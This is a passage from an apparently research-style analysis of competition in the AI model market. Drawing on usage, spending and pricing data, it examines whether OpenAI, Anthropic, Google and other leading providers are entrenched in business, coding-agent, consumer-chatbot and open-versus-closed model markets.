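OpenAI then recovered, as Kitson (2026) reported in August in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. By October OpenAI had reached 40.6 percent, but Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reported that Anthropic had also grown, to 44.8 percent. Both companies gained customers over those six months, so the figures are better evidence that new buyers can choose freely than that existing customers are leaving.

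Ramp's index gives a $20 subscription the same weight as a million-dollar bill. By Kharazian's figures, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive from Ramp's customers. If a few of those businesses moved their work elsewhere, the two companies' revenues could change sharply with little effect on the index. The sample also seems to miss much of Anthropic's growth. In October, the company's token sales to Ramp's customers rose only 0.5 percent, while its annualised revenue rose about 14 percent. Sales abroad and through cloud companies may explain part of the difference.

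### Claude Code and Codex

OpenAI's Codex grew quickly in 2026 despite Anthropic's early lead in automated programming, a field where programmers build habits and tools around the agent they use, which can entrench an early lead. Codex had about 600,000 weekly users at the start of the year, and from January to March it was less than a quarter of Claude Code's size. By June it had more than 5 million weekly users, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026), which attributes the growth to better models, a new desktop app and free usage allowances.

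Codex reached 20 million weekly users in August. In the four weeks to August 10, it grew by 20.8 percent and Claude Code by 5.2 percent, according to TickerTrends, a tracking firm cited in Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026). At those rates, Codex's size relative to Claude Code would double in about 20 weeks. However, about a fifth of Codex's users in June weren't developers, and nobody has published how many of the newer users pay much. Anthropic's total annualised revenue was still higher at the end of July, at about $65 billion against just over $40 billion for OpenAI.

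A poll from September seems to contradict these figures. *Claude Code vs Codex* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that three in four of the 138 developers who answered the technology site ZDNET used Claude Code, while a little more than a third used Codex. The developers were replying to a journalist's request, so they may not be typical, and the poll didn't measure how much work each tool did. The most common reason for choosing Claude Code, mentioned by 14 percent, was its ability to keep track of a large body of code. Another 7 percent preferred Codex, mainly because it was better value and had looser usage limits. These reasons concern the products themselves rather than the difficulty of switching.

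OpenAI's Codex grew more than thirtyfold in eight months despite Claude Code's lead, so Anthropic's position in programming was open to challenge. But OpenAI already had hundreds of millions of ChatGPT users to offer Codex to. A small company with an equally good tool might have done much worse.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

ChatGPT created the consumer market in late 2022 and has led it since. How secure its lead looks depends on the measure. Business Standard's *ChatGPT market share slips below 50% as Gemini, Claude gain ground* uses data from the research firm Sensor Tower on shares of monthly users. Kantrowitz's *New Data* (2026) uses figures from the firm Apptopia on daily app users in the United States. The Decoder's *ChatGPT still leads the chatbot market but its dominance is slipping* covers website visits, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026)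 combines website and app sessions for six chatbots.

| Measure | Period | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, worldwide | December 2024 to May 2026 | 65.3% to 46.4% | 18.2% to 27.7% |
| Daily app users, United States | January 2025 to January 2026 | 69.1% to 45.3% | 14.7% to 25.1% |
| Website visits, worldwide | February 2025 to February 2026 | 75.7% to 61.7% | 5.7% to 24.4% |
| Website and app sessions | September 2026 | over 81% | under 10% |

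Monthly user counts don't measure how often each person uses a chatbot. ChatGPT had about 61 billion sessions in September and 1.11 billion monthly users in May, or about 55 sessions per user. The five rival chatbots together had about 15 billion sessions. Gemini and Claude alone had 907 million users in May, so the rivals' average was probably below 17. The figures come from different firms and months, but the gap is wide. Many people have evidently added a second assistant while still using ChatGPT for most of their chats.

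Between December 2025 and May 2026, ChatGPT's monthly users rose from 1.05 billion to 1.11 billion, while its share fell from 52.8 to 46.4 percent. Gemini gained 129 million users in those months, and Claude grew from 60 million to 245 million. As in the example of the growing market, these figures give little evidence of how hard it is for an established ChatGPT user to leave.

Many people uninstalled ChatGPT after OpenAI made a deal with the US Department of War, as TechRadar's *ChatGPTs markedsandel faller for første gang under 50 %* reported, but the uninstall rate later fell back towards its average. This suggests that users could leave easily but most didn't want to.

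In a survey of enthusiasts reported in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), ChatGPT's users rated it an average of 4.16 on a five-point scale if it had been their first AI tool and 2.82 if they had come to it from another. Awan and colleagues attribute the difference to people getting used to the product they tried first. It could also reflect taste, because people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it and so dropped out of the comparison.

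The survey also asked 69 paying ChatGPT users what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent. 43.5 percent said they would keep their plan, 21.7 percent would downgrade, 20.3 percent would switch to a competitor and 14.5 percent would stop using AI tools. If they all did what they said, those who kept their plans would pay only 54 percent of what the whole group pays now (0.435 × 1.25), so OpenAI would lose much of its revenue from the group unless the downgraders still paid a lot. People often say they will leave and then stay, but these answers don't suggest that subscribers feel trapped.

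### Using several systems at once

Multihoming should make entrenchment less likely, but estimates of how common it is vary widely.

| Group | What counts as multihoming | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses on Azure, mid-2025 | More than one model in a month | almost 50% |
| Ramp businesses that buy AI, October 2026 | Paying both Anthropic and OpenAI | at least 50% |
| Users of chatbot apps, end of 2025 | At least two apps | 20% |
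| 170 respondents to Awan and colleagues, late 2025 | At least two assistants in six months | 82% |
| Developers polled by ZDNET, September 2026 | Both Claude Code and Codex | 22% |

Ramp doesn't publish the overlap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers, but its other figures imply a minimum. In October, 56.8 percent of businesses paid for some AI product. The shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4 percent, so at least 28.6 percent of businesses, or about half of those that bought AI, must have paid both.

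Awan and colleagues surveyed people they found mainly through Reddit and professional networks. These respondents used an average of 2.83 assistants, and nearly 80 percent used AI every day. Apptopia's figure of 20 percent, reported by Kantrowitz, is probably closer to the truth for ordinary users, though it was only 5 percent two years earlier.

On Azure, the share of businesses using several models in a month rose from about 25 percent in mid-2023 to about 50 percent in mid-2025, but one model still accounted for more than 90 percent of use at most of those businesses. Demirer and colleagues interpret this as experimentation. A business can try a new model on a few hundred requests in an afternoon, but moving its main product means repeating all its tests. Because new models appear every few weeks, more businesses will be trying one in any given month, even if few of them switch.

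Part of the increase may come from businesses using more than one model from the same supplier. OpenAI made nearly all the widely used models on Azure in that period, so a business that used GPT-4o for hard questions and a smaller OpenAI model for easy ones counted as using two models.

Fradkin reached a more optimistic conclusion about multihoming from apps on OpenRouter. The programming apps Cline and Roo Code both sent large amounts of work to Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models. But each app has many users, who can choose their own models, so an app can use several models heavily even if each user relies on only one.

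A second system that handles only 5 percent of a customer's work can weaken the main supplier's hold if the customer would move the other 95 percent to it once it became the better one. Azure's monthly averages can't show whether customers switch this way, but a record of each customer's choices before and after a major release could.

### Why customers pay more for closed models

The best evidence for entrenchment is that customers keep paying for closed models when open-weight ones score as well and cost far less. Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models on OpenRouter and found that open-weight models cost about 90 percent less than closed ones with the same test scores. They summarize the open models' share of tokens as consistently below 30 percent, but in their weekly data it rose from 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent in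 December.

In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) tried to estimate the value of this gap. They looked for closed models on OpenRouter that cost more and scored lower than an available open model, and calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70 percent if users of those closed models switched to the better open ones. Applied to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion, this implied savings of $24.8 billion in 2025. Other ways of estimating the market's size gave between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

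The calculation compares models only on price and test scores, so it counts any other advantage of a closed model as a missed saving. If a closed model is more reliable in a customer's own work, the customer gives up less by staying with it, or nothing. Nagle and Yue estimate that OpenRouter handled less than 1 percent of the market, so scaling up its data also multiplies any peculiarity of its users more than a hundredfold. The result is best read as the amount that the unmeasured reasons for choosing closed models would have to be worth. Nagle and Yue suggest switching costs, brand, trust, and distrust of foreign models as possible reasons, but their data can't separate them.

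Quality can explain some apparent cases of entrenchment. In April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60.4 percent on a programming test without extended reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9 percent, yet developers on OpenRouter used Claude more. Fradkin wondered whether Claude had strengths that the test didn't measure. However, his data ended less than three weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro first appeared. Google had overtaken Anthropic on OpenRouter by the middle of the year, which suggests that Claude's lead was at least partly due to the time developers took to switch.

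**Switching costs** are a poor explanation for the divide between open and closed models on OpenRouter, because developers there switch models the same way whether the models are open or closed. Lisk's (2026) student thesis, *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, estimates that when one closed product's price rises by 10 percent, use of another closed product rises by about 1.3 percent on average, but use of an open one rises by less than 0.1 percent. Substitution was about 15 times stronger within each group than between them. If the work of switching were the main obstacle, it should also have kept customers from moving between closed models such as Claude and Gemini.

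Lisk's model divided products into open and closed from the start, so it can measure how strong that boundary is but can't show whether a boundary between cheap and expensive models would fit the data better. Lisk also had to assume the size of the wider market. Changing that assumption moved the estimated response to a product's own price from −0.78 to −1.10 but left the ratio of 15 almost unchanged.

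Customers don't always choose the cheapest host, even when the models are identical. Several hosts may offer the same open-weight model at different prices. Demirer and colleagues compared these hosts day by day and found that a price 1 percent higher went with 1.08 to 1.11 percent less use. If customers cared only about price, a slightly cheaper host would take nearly all the business. Hosts also differ in speed and reliability, and OpenRouter's software chooses the host for many requests, so the estimate only partly reflects customers' decisions.

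It also doesn't measure how total demand responds to price, since a customer who moves to a cheaper host isn't necessarily using more AI. Demirer and colleagues expect the short-run elasticity for the whole market to be substantially smaller. If it were 0.8, halving all prices would reduce the industry's revenue by about 13 percent. Over several years the response could be much larger, because businesses need time to find new uses. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, a later version by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, includes findings on entry, prices, turnover and differentiation in its abstract, but none on elasticities or multihoming.

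**Trust and brand** fit Lisk's result better than switching costs do. Chinese companies make many of the best open-weight models, and businesses that won't use them have a weaker set of open models to choose from. Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six. In October, Epoch AI put the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months, so general test scores may understate the gap for some difficult work.

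Getting a better model three months earlier can be worth a lot to some customers. Suppose a company spends $1 million a year on a closed model, and an equally good open one arrives three months later at a sixth of the price, the average ratio that Nagle and Yue found. Always using the open model would save about $833,000 a year. But if the company employs 50 programmers at $200,000 each, the newest closed model is worth paying for as long as it makes them more than 8.3 percent more productive than an open model three months behind it would. A company that translates product descriptions would gain much less from the newest model and could safely wait.

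**Scarce compute** can also keep a weaker or more expensive product in use. A runner-up's customers may seem loyal when the leader lacks the chips to serve them. The shortage explains why several companies survive better than it explains the preference for closed models, because any firm with enough chips can host an open-weight model. By late 2025, some of these models had more than 20 hosts.

Open models' share on OpenRouter rose by 20 percentage points in eight months and then fell by as much in four, mainly because developers adopted closed xAI models such as Grok Code Fast 1. These swings are evidence against strong lock-in, at least on that platform. The quick switch to a cheap closed model also suggests that many users cared more about price than about being able to download the weights.

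### The leading companies as a group

A group of companies can be entrenched even if the leader changes often. If five companies took turns having the best model, and customers moved to the new leader each time, every measure of switching would be high. But the five would still be entrenched as a group if no sixth company could join them, even with a better or cheaper model.

ChatGPT's share of monthly consumer users fell by nearly 19 percentage points between December 2024 and May 2026, but the top of the market remained just as concentrated because those losses went mainly to Gemini and Claude, which also belong to large American companies. ChatGPT and Gemini together had 83.5 percent of users in December 2024 and 74.1 percent in May 2026. Adding Claude brings the later figure to 84.4 percent. None of the others in Sensor Tower's ranking had more than 3.3 percent.

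Developers on OpenRouter spread their use a little more widely. Google, xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek handled 87 percent of the tokens in Lisk's sample between August 2025 and February 2026. DeepSeek is Chinese and publishes its weights, so an outsider could still join the most-used companies. But Nagle and Yue found that closed models received over 95 percent of what customers spent through OpenRouter.

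Entry has been easy for makers of open-weight models and hard for makers of closed ones. The number of companies and research groups with a model on OpenRouter rose from 43 to 85 during 2025. Of those 85, 75 specialised in open models and only 10 in closed ones, and the number specialising in closed models hadn't changed since April. The counts include every developer that had ever offered a model there, so they don't fall when one leaves, but they do show that no new closed-model company joined in eight months of very fast growth. One likely reason is the rising cost of a leading model, which Korinek and Vipra expect to limit the number of sellers.

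The most successful recent entrant is xAI, now part of SpaceXAI. In October 2026, 6.3 percent of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, up from 4.1 percent a month earlier. Kharazian expects a race between three companies, citing SpaceXAI's coding tool, its popular consumer agent and its "immense compute advantage." Anthropic was in a similar position in spring 2025, when its share of Ramp's businesses was below 9 percent, and it led the index a year later.

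These cases show that a newcomer can break into the group within two or three years, but it seems to need ample computing power of its own or large companies backing it. SpaceXAI has so much computing power that it rents some to Anthropic, and Anthropic had Amazon and Google as investors. A start-up with a better model but neither of these advantages might not be able to serve any customers it won.

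It is easier to find AI companies that have lost ground than ones that have left the market. Meta's Llama models led several kinds of work on OpenRouter early in 2025, but by the end of the year Google led in just over half of the categories and Meta in none of the major ones that Demirer and colleagues discuss. Meta's assistant had 2.5 percent of consumers in May 2026, and Microsoft's Copilot had 1.6 percent. Neither company had to leave the market, because both have large profits from other businesses, and Meta has since returned with new models. A company that depends only on AI revenue might not survive such a decline, so companies that can cover the cost of their mistakes may be more likely to stay in the group.

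Falling prices suggest that the group's members compete hard with one another. The average price that Ramp's businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21 percent in one month in autumn 2026, and Kharazian expects new entrants to speed up the decline. But competition within the group doesn't prove that outsiders can join it, and may even keep them out, since a start-up has to match the lower prices before it has enough customers to cover its costs.

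Open-weight models have so far only partly tested whether the leading closed models are entrenched. They are much cheaper but have usually been a few months behind, so businesses that stayed with Claude or GPT may simply have wanted the best model. If an open-weight model became clearly better, that explanation would no longer hold. Dozens of companies could host the model, and how quickly customers switched to it would show how much the leading companies' position depends on something other than their models.
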